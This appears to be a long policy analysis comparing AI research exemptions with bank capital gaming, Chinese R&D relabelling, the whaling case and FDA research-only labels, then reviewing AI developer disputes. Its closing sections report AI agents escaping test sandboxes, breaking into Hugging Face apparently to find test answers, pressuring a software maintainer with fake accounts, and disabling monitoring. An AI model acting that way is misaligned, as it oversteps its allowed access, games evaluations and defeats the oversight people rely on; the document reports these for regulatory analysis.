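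The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) called window-dressing "unacceptable" and proposed changes to the framework, mainly averaging figures over the year. The IIF (2024), a trade association for the financial industry, replied that the proposal lacked robust evidence of such behaviour. Banks have other reasons to be less active at the end of December, when many of their customers are less active too, and the committee itself estimated that about half of the contraction was not due to window-dressing. The committee went ahead and published final amendments on 16 October 2026 (Basel Committee, 2026).

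AI rules also have reporting dates, such as a model's release and California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. A developer could restrict its riskiest internal agents during an assessment and loosen the restrictions afterwards, and each report would still be accurate for the day it described.

### Risk models that banks run themselves

Since 2007, the Basel II rules have let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans. For each borrower, the bank estimates the probability of default within a year, and a formula turns that probability into a risk weight. For these banks, the formula replaced the 1988 accord's flat weight for company loans. Supervisors had to approve each model, and a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years.

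*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses Germany's gradual introduction of the system. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 adopted it, moving their loans to it one portfolio at a time over several years. During the transition, two banks could therefore have loans to the same company under different rules. Both estimated the company's probability of default, but only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement.

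The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower for the same company in the same year. At the median estimated default probability of 0.38%, a bank needed €5.19 million of capital for a €100 million unsecured loan. Correcting the estimate would have raised this to between €5.85 million and €6.09 million.

The gap was wider when Behn and colleagues compared the estimates with actual defaults. They sorted the loans under the new system into four equal groups by reported risk. In the safest group, the banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. A small understatement saves the most capital in this group because the formula is steepest for very safe borrowers. Using actual default rates for all four groups would have raised the required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%. That total is rougher than the comparison between banks because the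 period from 2008 to 2012 included a recession, although the banks understated risk in every year.

Several findings suggest that the banks knew they were understating risk. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default than other banks did for the same company. The mismatch between risk weights and losses was worse under the version of the system that let banks estimate more of the inputs. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated, which makes little sense if they believed their own figures. The interest evidence is the weakest, because Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayments and company accounts for a small part of the sample.

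The understatement came mainly from new loans. The banks don't seem to have rewritten old estimates, a change supervisors would have noticed. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks left out unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's managers, that outsiders couldn't easily check.

New loans could also have looked safer than they were even if every bank had been honest, because a company tends to borrow from the bank that offers the best terms, which is often the bank whose model is too optimistic about that company. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, though they think the interest rates count against it. In either case, the banks held too little capital for the risk. The 45 banks also increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others while the reported risk fell, which is worse for safety than if they had only relabelled existing loans.

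In the United States, when several banks share one large loan, each reports to regulators its own estimate of the probability that the borrower will default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared these estimates for 15 very large banks between 2010 and 2013. On average, the most optimistic bank's estimates were 25% below the median for the same loan, and the most cautious bank's were 69% above it.

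Banks with less capital tended to make more optimistic estimates of default risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with a default estimate 0.07 percentage points lower. The link was stronger for large loans, which affect the capital ratio more, and for loans to privately held companies, about which outsiders know less. For a typical loan, cutting the default estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the risk weight from about 90% to 75%, which reduces the capital required for $100 million of lending from $7.2 million to $6 million.

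Plosser and Santos compared banks' risk estimates with one another, not with actual defaults, so the cautious banks may have been the ones that were wrong. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital. A bank with little capital might also simply be more relaxed about risk. To test this, Plosser and Santos followed the same banks over time and found that a bank's estimates fell when its capital ratio fell, which a fixed attitude to risk would not explain.

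Other studies suggest that banks' risk estimates can differ for reasons other than gaming. In a 2013 Federal Reserve study of nine banks, Firestone and Rezende found large differences in default estimates, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues attribute such differences to banks' models and private information as well as their incentives.

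A frontier developer has much the same discretion as these banks if it sets its own risk thresholds, as California's law allows, and then decides whether its model has crossed them. Behn and colleagues detected the German banks' understatement by checking nearly 238,000 observations of loans against defaults within a year. No such record exists for catastrophic harm from AI, and compiling one would mean waiting for catastrophes to happen. The American method is easier to copy. Several independent evaluators could assess the same model, and a regulator could check whether the developer's own risk estimate was consistently the lowest.

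## Activity labelled as research: tax records and court cases

The banks in the previous two sections relabelled loans and guarantees. Tax offices, courts and product regulators have had to decide whether work labelled "research" deserves the favourable treatment that research receives. Only the tax evidence measures relabelling across thousands of firms. The other evidence comes from individual disputes, which show what a judge or regulator can examine when the label is in doubt.

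### Office costs that became research

China's InnoCom programme cuts income tax for "high-tech" companies. From 2008, companies that qualified paid 15% of their profit instead of the standard 25%. One condition was a minimum level of spending on research and development (R&D): 6% of sales for small firms, 4% for medium firms and 3% for firms with sales above 200 million yuan (about $30 million). Each minimum was a notch, because a company that reached it and met the other conditions paid the lower rate on its whole profit.

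A company with sales of 1 billion yuan, a taxable profit of 100 million yuan and R&D spending of 24 million yuan would be 6 million yuan short of the 3% line. If it described 6 million yuan of ordinary office costs as R&D, its tax bill would fall from 25 million to 15 million yuan even though it had done no extra research.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, looked for this in tax records from 2008 to 2011, which covered about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Firms clustered just above the line for their own size group and not at the lines for the other groups. Large foreign-owned firms paid low tax rates before 2008 and didn't cluster then, but they began to cluster at 3% once the 2008 reform ended those rates. The tax cut therefore almost certainly caused the clustering, but the clustering alone doesn't show whether firms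 reached the line by doing more research or by relabelling other costs as research.

Relabelling could be detected because Chinese accounting rules put R&D under administrative expenses, together with office salaries, business travel and office equipment. When a firm renames an office cost as research, its total administrative expenses stay the same and the non-research part shrinks. Among large firms, the non-research part dropped at the 3% threshold by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to report. It dropped by 1.3% of sales for medium firms and 1.4% for small firms at their own thresholds. Chen and colleagues found no drop when they tested each group against the other groups' thresholds, and no sign that firms had manipulated their sales figures or other kinds of expense. Firms could not easily invent purchases, because the tax office held invoices from their suppliers,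 but an invoice for a computer doesn't show whether an engineer or an accountant used it.

Firms that joined the programme differed from those that stayed out, so the size of the drop does not directly measure relabelling. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm weighs the tax saving against the costs of real research, relabelling and certification, and adjusted it until the simulated firms resembled the real ones. In this model, relabelling made up 24.2% of reported R&D on average, ranging from 4.3% for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3% for one at the ninetieth. The estimate applies to large firms that met the programme's R&D threshold because of the tax cut. Large firms as a whole did more than 80% of all R&D. Real research also rose, by 16.4% for the median firm. Between 50% and 64% of the large firms that could have joined the programme did not.

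The 24.2% figure is less certain than the drop in office costs. In a 2018 draft, revised in 2019, Chen, Liu and colleagues estimated that relabelling accounted for 30% of the *increase* in reported R&D. The two figures measure different things, but that does not seem to explain the whole difference. If a typical firm raised its real research by 16.4% and relabelling made up 24.2% of what it then reported, relabelling would account for roughly two-thirds of the increase, far more than 30%. The estimate therefore seems to have changed a good deal as the model developed.

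Some of the drop might also be innocent, since a firm may have moved money from its offices to its laboratories or started to count research costs it had previously overlooked. Chen and colleagues accepted this possibility, but their other estimates barely changed when they assumed that a quarter of the drop was real. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) makes the general point that a researcher who sees only reported figures needs outside records or a model to separate real responses from relabelling.

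Later work has not overturned the finding. König, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Innovation versus imitation*, estimate that fewer than 10% of Chinese manufacturers "fudge" their R&D. This is compatible with the finding because the estimate is a share of firms, not of spending, and most manufacturers were far from an InnoCom threshold. *Tax incentives and upward R&D manipulation* links a separate Chinese tax deduction to inflated R&D spending at listed companies between 2007 and 2018.

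Chen and colleagues also used their model to compare policies, and found that a bigger reward attracted more relabelling. With the line at 6% of sales, cutting the preferential tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points. Where relabelling was easy, a notch could work better than a smooth tax credit, because inspectors could concentrate on the few firms that applied. This is some evidence against always replacing notches with gradual scales. An AI regulator would likewise have very few claims and could check each one closely.

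Relabelling persisted in China, however, even though InnoCom applicants had to pass a special audit. Chen and colleagues think an auditor would find it hard to identify relabelling in any single firm. They detected it by comparing thousands of firms. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could not make that kind of comparison and would have to judge each project on its own facts, as the International Court of Justice did with Japan's whaling.

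### Whaling in the Antarctic

The whaling convention of 1946 lets a government issue permits to "kill, take and treat whales for purposes of scientific research". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the convention's other rules, and the permit holder may sell the meat. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a ban on commercial whaling. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986 and started a research programme, JARPA, in the Antarctic the following season. JARPA killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. JARPA II replaced it in 2005, with annual targets of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales.

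Australia sued Japan in 2010 over its whaling programme, JARPA II, and the International Court of Justice found against Japan by twelve votes to four in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The case is useful for AI law mainly because the judges chose to ask whether Japan killed the whales *for purposes of* research, as the exemption required. Australia wanted them to define scientific research by four criteria, including achievable objectives and peer review. The court rejected the criteria and offered no definition of its own. It accepted that JARPA II involved activities that could broadly be called scientific research, but it decided whether the killing was for purposes of research by asking whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

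The test is objective. Japan's own opinion of its programme could not settle the matter, and neither could the private motives of its officials. Japan was free to have other aims and to fund its research by selling meat, as long as the research objectives alone justified killing that many whales. Several facts persuaded the court that they did not:

- The minke target was about double that of JARPA's last years, though the two programmes had much the same objectives.
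- By Japan's own calculations, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year were too few to answer its research questions.
- Japan killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks at all. Its minke catch fell from 853 in the first season to 103 in 2012–13, yet it never revised the objectives or the targets.
- The court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether methods that don't kill whales could replace some of the catch.
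- Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales and could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which related to the programme's objectives.

The gap between the targets and the catch seems to have been especially damaging to Japan's case. Japan maintained that the smaller catch could still produce meaningful results, which made it hard to explain why it had needed 850 whales.

The court found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit the research plan for scientific review. It still rejected Japan's claim to the exemption, but the judges could compare the objectives and numbers in the plan with what Japan had actually done. If an AI developer could claim a research exemption without filing a plan, a court would have much less to compare with the developer's conduct.

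A weakness of the test is that the claimant picks the objectives. The court would not judge their scientific importance, so a careful claimant could state objectives broad enough to justify a large programme. A developer that said it was studying "how people use advanced models at work" could more easily defend giving thousands of companies access than one that said it was testing for a particular fault.

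The court's order that Japan revoke JARPA II's permits also came late, more than eight years after the programme began. A frontier AI model would have been obsolete for years by then.

The UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014) reported on the day of the ruling that Japan said it would comply. The order covered only JARPA II. Australia had also asked for a general order against permits for non-scientific whaling, but the court thought this unnecessary because the convention already forbade them and the judges expected Japan to take account of their reasoning in any future permits.

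Japan paused for a season, then launched a redesigned 12-year programme, NEWREP-A, in late 2015. Its target of 333 minke whales a year fits the figure of about 330 that Yew and colleagues cite in their example of a gamed exemption. The new target was 61% below the old one but more than three times the catch of 2012–13. Japan also excluded disputes over living marine resources from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, so Australia could not easily bring a second case. In 2019 Japan left the convention, stopped whaling in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

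The judgment therefore ended one programme, and Japan learned from it how to design the next, NEWREP-A. No court ruled on NEWREP-A, so it is unknown whether it would have passed the same test. An AI developer could learn from a ruling in the same way, but it cannot choose which courts may hear a case against it. A state can leave a treaty, while a developer would have to leave the market to escape a national law.

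### Test kits sold "for research use only"

American medical regulators face a simpler version of the problem, in which a company sells the same product to researchers and to clinics. The law firm Mintz (2024) explains that a company may sell diagnostic tests without authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for certain scientific studies, but not for diagnosing patients. A company that prints "For Research Use Only" on the box can therefore skip a costly review, provided the label is true.

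The FDA decides whether a research-only label is true by looking at how the company sells the product. In March 2025 it sent a warning letter to DRG Instruments, a German company that sold a kit labelled for research use only, which measured the hormone cortisol in saliva. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq describes the evidence. DRG's distribution records showed that its buyers included firms whose business is analysing clinical samples, and the FDA saw no sign that those firms did research. DRG's website also suggested that patients could carry out the procedure themselves. The FDA concluded that the kit "appears intended for clinical diagnostic use" (quoted in Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026). According to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA also accused DRG of misrepresenting the product's regulatory status.

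The FDA sent an earlier letter to Agena Bioscience, which sold a panel of colon tests for use on its own laboratory machines. The panel had a research-only label, but the FDA considered it a clinical product that needed authorisation, according to Holland & Knight (2024), another law firm. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA relied on distribution records and a customer list. Holland & Knight also warns that companies selling AI-assisted research platforms may not be able to rely on the research-only label.

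This approach does not require the FDA to define research or determine anyone's intent. It also needs far less evidence than the whaling case, which took nearly four years to decide. But a buyer's identity is weak evidence on its own, because a hospital laboratory may both treat patients and run studies. The FDA's point about DRG's customers was stronger because the agency had looked for signs of research and found none. Warning letters are also accusations, not court findings, and two of them are little evidence of how many companies misuse the label.

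The same field has an equivalent of internal deployment, in which laboratories design a test and use it themselves without selling it as a kit. The FDA had long chosen not to enforce most of its rules against such tests. It tried to end that policy with a new rule, but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, and Mondaq reports that the FDA let its deadline to appeal pass in May 2025. The manufacturer of a kit needs authorisation and a laboratory that makes its own test generally does not, though a patient may get much the same result from either. Customer lists don't help with the laboratory's test, because the laboratory doesn't sell the test itself to anyone.

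### A university that lost its research exemption

Duke University's case shows that a strict test for a research exemption can exclude real research. The physicist John Madey moved a laser laboratory from Stanford to Duke in 1989 and owned two patents that covered some of the equipment. After he resigned in 1998, Duke kept using the equipment, and he sued for infringement. Duke relied on the experimental use defence, an exemption that American courts had created for people who use a patented invention only to experiment.

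The trial court accepted this defence, largely because Duke stated in its patent policy that it did not do research "principally for the purpose of developing patents and commercial applications". Madey replied that Duke was in the business of winning grants and finding commercial uses for its academic work. The trial judge called this speculation and ruled that Madey had not produced enough concrete evidence to rebut Duke's stated purpose.

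On appeal, the Federal Circuit's *Madey v. Duke University* (2002) held that the trial court had applied the defence wrongly. According to the Duke Chronicle (2002), the university's newspaper, the trial court had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. It had also given too much weight to Duke's non-profit status. In a passage quoted on Mondaq, the appeal judges told it to look instead at "the legitimate business Duke is involved in". UNCTAD's *Madey v. Duke University, 307 F.3d 1351 (Fed. Cir. 2002)* summarises the resulting rule: the defence protects only use that is "solely for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry", which excludes use that furthers an institution's legitimate business, whether or not the institution hopes to make money.

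A university's business is teaching and research, so almost any serious experiment on campus furthers it. Cai, in *Madey v. Duke University*, concluded that the court had practically eliminated the defence for academic research. Saunders (2003) argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that the judges were wrong to describe university research as driven by competition for prestige, students and grants. These criticisms are persuasive if the purpose of an exemption is to protect science. The trial court had decided the case on the claimant's own description, and the appeal court instead applied a test that hardly any working scientist could pass.

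In AI law, a test like this would stop a frontier developer from calling its commercial work research, but it would also deny the exemption to the university groups lawmakers meant it for. A court could reach a similar result under the EU AI Act's "sole purpose" wording if it treated winning grants or attracting students as a second purpose.

Duke did win on one piece of equipment, a test stand for microwave guns. Duke and Madey had built the stand, and it stood in Duke's laboratory, but it belonged to North Carolina Central University under a government contract. A professor from that university held the key switch needed to run it and testified that he knew of no one at Duke who had used it after June 1997. The appeal court agreed that Duke had not infringed, because Duke neither owned nor controlled the stand.

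The sponsor of a bank conduit would probably have failed this test, since it usually managed the conduit's assets itself. A developer that set up a research institute could pass if the institute really decided who ran the model. But the proof of control at Duke relied heavily on one professor's testimony, and the trial court dismissed Madey's doubts about it as "mere speculation". An outsider would find it just as hard to show that a developer's staff were secretly using an institute's model.

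### Who holds the evidence

In all four examples, the claimant knew things about its own work that others could not easily check.

| Example | Role of the stated purpose | Facts that mattered most | Evidence mainly in the claimant's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax cut | A firm's label stood unless an audit rejected it | Office costs that dropped exactly at the line | What each expense had really paid for |
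| Whaling | A yardstick for judging the programme, not proof | Scale, actual catch and published results | How Japan chose its targets and what alternatives it considered |
| Research-only test kits | The label counted for little when sales contradicted it | Customers and website claims | Distribution records and customer lists |
| Madey v. Duke | Decisive at trial but not on appeal | Benefit to the university's own business | How staff used the equipment, and for which projects |

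Outsiders can sometimes produce their own evidence. Australia and others had spent years developing ways to study whales without killing them, such as satellite tags and small tissue samples. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling*, this work allowed Australia to argue that Japan could get much of its data without killing whales. AI researchers could similarly try to show that a developer's stated research question can be answered with only a small model or a few dozen testers. They wouldn't need access to the developer's model to do this, but the developer might reply that the behaviour it wants to study appears only in the most capable systems.

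When evidence is missing, the burden of proof often decides the case. Madey had directed the laboratory for most of a decade and knew far more about it than an outsider would usually know about an AI company, but he lost at trial when he had to prove that Duke's purpose was commercial. In the whaling case, gaps in the record counted against Japan. The court repeatedly noted that Japan had not explained its choices, and concluded that the evidence did not establish that the programme was reasonable. If a law requires anyone claiming a research exemption to prove that they qualify, they have a reason to keep records and show them. Honest researchers have to keep those records too, which is substantial work for a small university group but minor for a company that trains frontier models.

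A list of an AI developer's customers would help to expose a commercial preview that the developer called an evaluation, but it would be no use for a model that never leaves the company. Published papers are also an uncertain guide, since a laboratory may have good security reasons to keep its results secret, and a company can publish papers about a model that its engineers use all day for product work. For internal research, the most promising approach is probably to compare the scale of the activity with the questions it was meant to answer, as the judges did in the whaling case. A regulator could ask how many staff use the model, how much computing power they use to run it and what tasks they give it, but only the developer would have that information.

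## What has been observed at AI developers

No documented case shows an AI developer using a legal research or open-release exemption to escape a safety duty. The public record contains disputes over whether a model's label excused a missing safety report, complaints that OpenAI broke California's law, and incidents of models affecting outsiders before release. Nearly all of this comes from journalists, campaigners, the companies themselves and one state lawsuit. This evidence is much thinner than bank returns or Chinese tax records, and it covers public releases far better than internal work.

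### Labels that explained a missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. It advertised it as better than its rivals but published no model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company used experimental releases to collect feedback from a limited rollout, and that the card would follow when the model went into production. But by then Google had announced that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap" and, as TIME points out, had given it to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

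Google published a model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document on specific evaluations, which reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three voluntary promises that seemed to apply to the model. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the state of the art. It had made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nolan and Kahn mention no exception for experimental models. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul promise and wrote that the "experimental" label "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". Google replied that it was keeping its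 commitments. It had earlier told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate".

Google used the label to explain the missing card, but it may not have chosen the label for that purpose. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page says the company had also released an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, "as an experimental model only". The names also do not seem to have had a fixed meaning. A footnote in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card says the company first called the March version "Preview" and renamed it "Experimental" once a newer version appeared in May.

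Google's promises were voluntary, so it was not avoiding a law. If SB 53 had been in force, Google would have needed to argue that it gave hundreds of millions of people access primarily to evaluate the model. Doshi's explanation would have helped, but the company's announcement would have made the argument hard to win. Google said it had already run its safety tests, so the label mainly gave it a few more weeks before it had to publish the results. Some outside testing also came late, because Google gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, only after the release.

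OpenAI gave a different reason when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. It told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (AllSides, 2025). *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI argued its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks.

That argument fits one reading of the White House promise, which covered only models more powerful than the "current" state of the art. GPT-4.1 fell outside the promise if "current" meant the day of each release, but was probably covered if it meant July 2023. OpenAI evidently preferred the reading that required less of it, but the promise was vague and that reading is arguable, so this is not a clear case of avoidance.

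The episode also shows a weakness in defining "frontier" by comparison with other models. A developer with one very strong model could describe everything else it sells as behind the frontier. SB 53's fixed computing threshold prevents this, because a model trained with enough computation stays a frontier model even after a better one appears.

Some outsiders thought GPT-4.1 needed a safety report. SplxAI, a company that sells AI security testing, ran about 1,000 simulated conversations with a financial-advice chatbot. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to wander off topic and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI got better results after spending four to five hours writing new instructions for the chatbot. The test shows that a safety report could have been useful to a customer, but it does little to show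 that GPT-4.1 belonged at the frontier, because it concerned everyday misuse rather than the catastrophic risks that frontier laws address.

A research label does not always mean less disclosure. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" and still published a full *GPT-4.5 System Card*, its name for a safety report. Companies also missed deadlines without relying on a label, as far as press reports show. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, and TIME found in August 2025 that xAI had published none for Grok 4. Haste or indifference could explain some of the missing documents just as well as a plan to exploit labels.

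### Allegations under California's law

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers in California to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A month later, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating that requirement.

The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as "high" under the Preparedness Framework, the company's own system for classifying dangerous capabilities. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework required extra safeguards for models with this rating, such as measures to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place.

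OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests had found no long-range autonomy, though it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy measures. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was unambiguous.

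OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning from the start, but it published the clarification in the same document that relied on it, so outsiders could not tell whether the interpretation came before the result. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also promotes the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". A long coding job does not necessarily involve the kind of autonomy the framework meant, but the two statements are in tension.

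The Midas Project made a second complaint in September. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53, with risk tiers for cyber attacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three in every category. Its safety reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its safety work. The Midas Project objected that the older framework does not assess loss of control.

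The September complaint is easier to check because anyone can see that the tiers are missing from the published reports. OpenAI might have assigned them privately, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy the law. Both violations remain allegations, with no known public ruling on either complaint. In February, the California attorney general's office declined to confirm whether it was investigating.

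In both complaints, OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the test and interpreted the result, so the cases resemble the banks' self-measured risk more than the conduits. Neither involves a research or open-release exemption, and a developer under SB 53 may not need one if it can write a lenient framework. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company can also change its framework if it finds it inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger levels.

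### Limited previews and internal use

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and the full model in July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the initial release at the government's request. OpenAI published a safety report for the preview too, although a developer could in principle use a limited release to postpone the duties that come with deployment. The preview is therefore better evidence that a government can ask for limited access than that a developer has used it to avoid those duties.

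Whether such a preview counts as deployment under SB 53 depends on its primary purpose, not on the number of customers. That purpose can change without an announcement, for example when a customer keeps using the model after its trial ends. The British lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. That definition would have settled the Gemini dispute in their favour, but it would exclude every preview for selected customers, however large or profitable.

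Very little is known about how long developers use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before release, but that is a single figure from several years ago, and Kwon and Casper give no typical duration. There are only hints for newer models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which covers OpenAI's investigation of a July 2026 security incident, mentions an internal model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so at least one related model was running inside the company before then, but the article does not establish when it started running or whether anyone relied on it for ordinary work.

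Developers intend to rely on internal models. Kwon and Casper quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as setting a goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". These statements are not evidence that anyone has kept a model internal to avoid a duty.

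### Incidents during research and testing

A research exemption rests partly on the idea that a model can do little harm to the public before it is released. Several incidents in 2026 count against that idea. The most serious known one began in an internal OpenAI test in July.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had turned off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. In its technical report, OpenAI called this "routine testing" of an internal-only research model. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to Axios, a version of GPT-5.6 took part, but the research model was mainly responsible.

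California alleged in its complaint that the intrusion involved about 700 AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer data sets but did not affect its other customer-facing services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

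OpenAI first called the research model "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI (2026) said that it was a research prototype "never intended for public release" and that the company had since deactivated it. The second description may just have been more accurate. But rules based on market release are least likely to cover prototypes that will never reach the market, and this one still harmed another company.

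The other known incidents also arose outside ordinary product use.

| Incident | Stage | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 | Test in which a researcher asked it to leave an isolated system | It went further than asked and reached the wider internet |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, disclosed July 2026 | Before release | It left its isolated environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub |
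| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Internal evaluation | Agents accessed five customer data sets |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, July 2026 | Evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute | It submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer |
| OpenAI agents, reported October 2026 | Internal deployment | They suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring inside the company |

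KQED reports the April incident and the GitHub post. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the British test, which the institute ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The institute says no harm resulted. The test matters for the American definitions because an outside evaluator had the model for a genuine evaluation, so the label was correct but the activity still reached outsiders. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions the agents that disabled monitoring, which OpenAI disclosed itself.

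These cases cannot show that testing is more dangerous than product use, because nobody has published the total number of tests and evaluators deliberately create conditions that bring out dangerous abilities. The cases also give a reason to protect research. OpenAI was trying to find out how capable its model was at hacking, which a safety regulator would want it to know. If every such test brought the full duties of a public release, developers might run fewer of them. But rules can excuse a developer from publishing a release report on a prototype while still requiring it to contain the prototype and report any escape.

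California's SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. KQED concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it, because the law covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion may not have applied. The state would still have needed to show both the deception and the increased risk. In the EU, the Article 2(8) exclusion might well have applied, since OpenAI had not planned a test in real-world conditions.

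California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November over what his department called "unsafe experiments" (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and said it had published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

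If the figures are right, the public knew about no more than a third of the incidents. That would not prove that OpenAI was avoiding the rules, since it may have had no duty to publish the rest. Xinhua describes the claims as resting on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and mentions no claim under SB 53. A state can therefore use general law against research conduct even when a frontier AI law has gaps, but in this case it acted four months after the damage. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, that U.S. Representative Suhas Subramanyam had proposed adding rules on containing models to the act.

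### How far the bank evidence carries over

Many conduits would probably have lost money without the capital saving. The direct cost of AI safety duties appears much smaller in proportion. Yew and colleagues cite a top estimate of €400,000 for the EU AI Act, which is about 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53's heaviest duties begin. Frontier duties could easily cost far more, because evaluating a powerful model takes specialists and computing time. But even a hundred times the estimate, €40 million, would be only 0.4% of €10 billion in revenue. Their other estimate, 17% of development costs, would come to €170 million on a €1 billion project, but the cost of writing a framework or reporting incidents probably does not rise in proportion to the training budget. There seem to be no comparable estimates for the American laws.

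Delay could cost much more than compliance. If a new model would earn €5 million a day and its safety report needed another 22 days, the time Google took over its first Gemini card, waiting would postpone €110 million of revenue. That is 275 times the €400,000 estimate for compliance. Most of the money would arrive later, but some customers might choose a rival and stay with it. A developer can avoid most of the delay by writing the report while it tests the model, so a research or open-release label saves the most for a company that has left the work until the end.

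A company that publishes its failures may also be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. Bonta's complaint, for example, draws on OpenAI's own reports about agents that disabled monitoring. But Bonta also criticizes OpenAI for disclosing too little, and a company that hides an incident risks a worse case later. It is hard to tell from a single lawsuit which effect is stronger.

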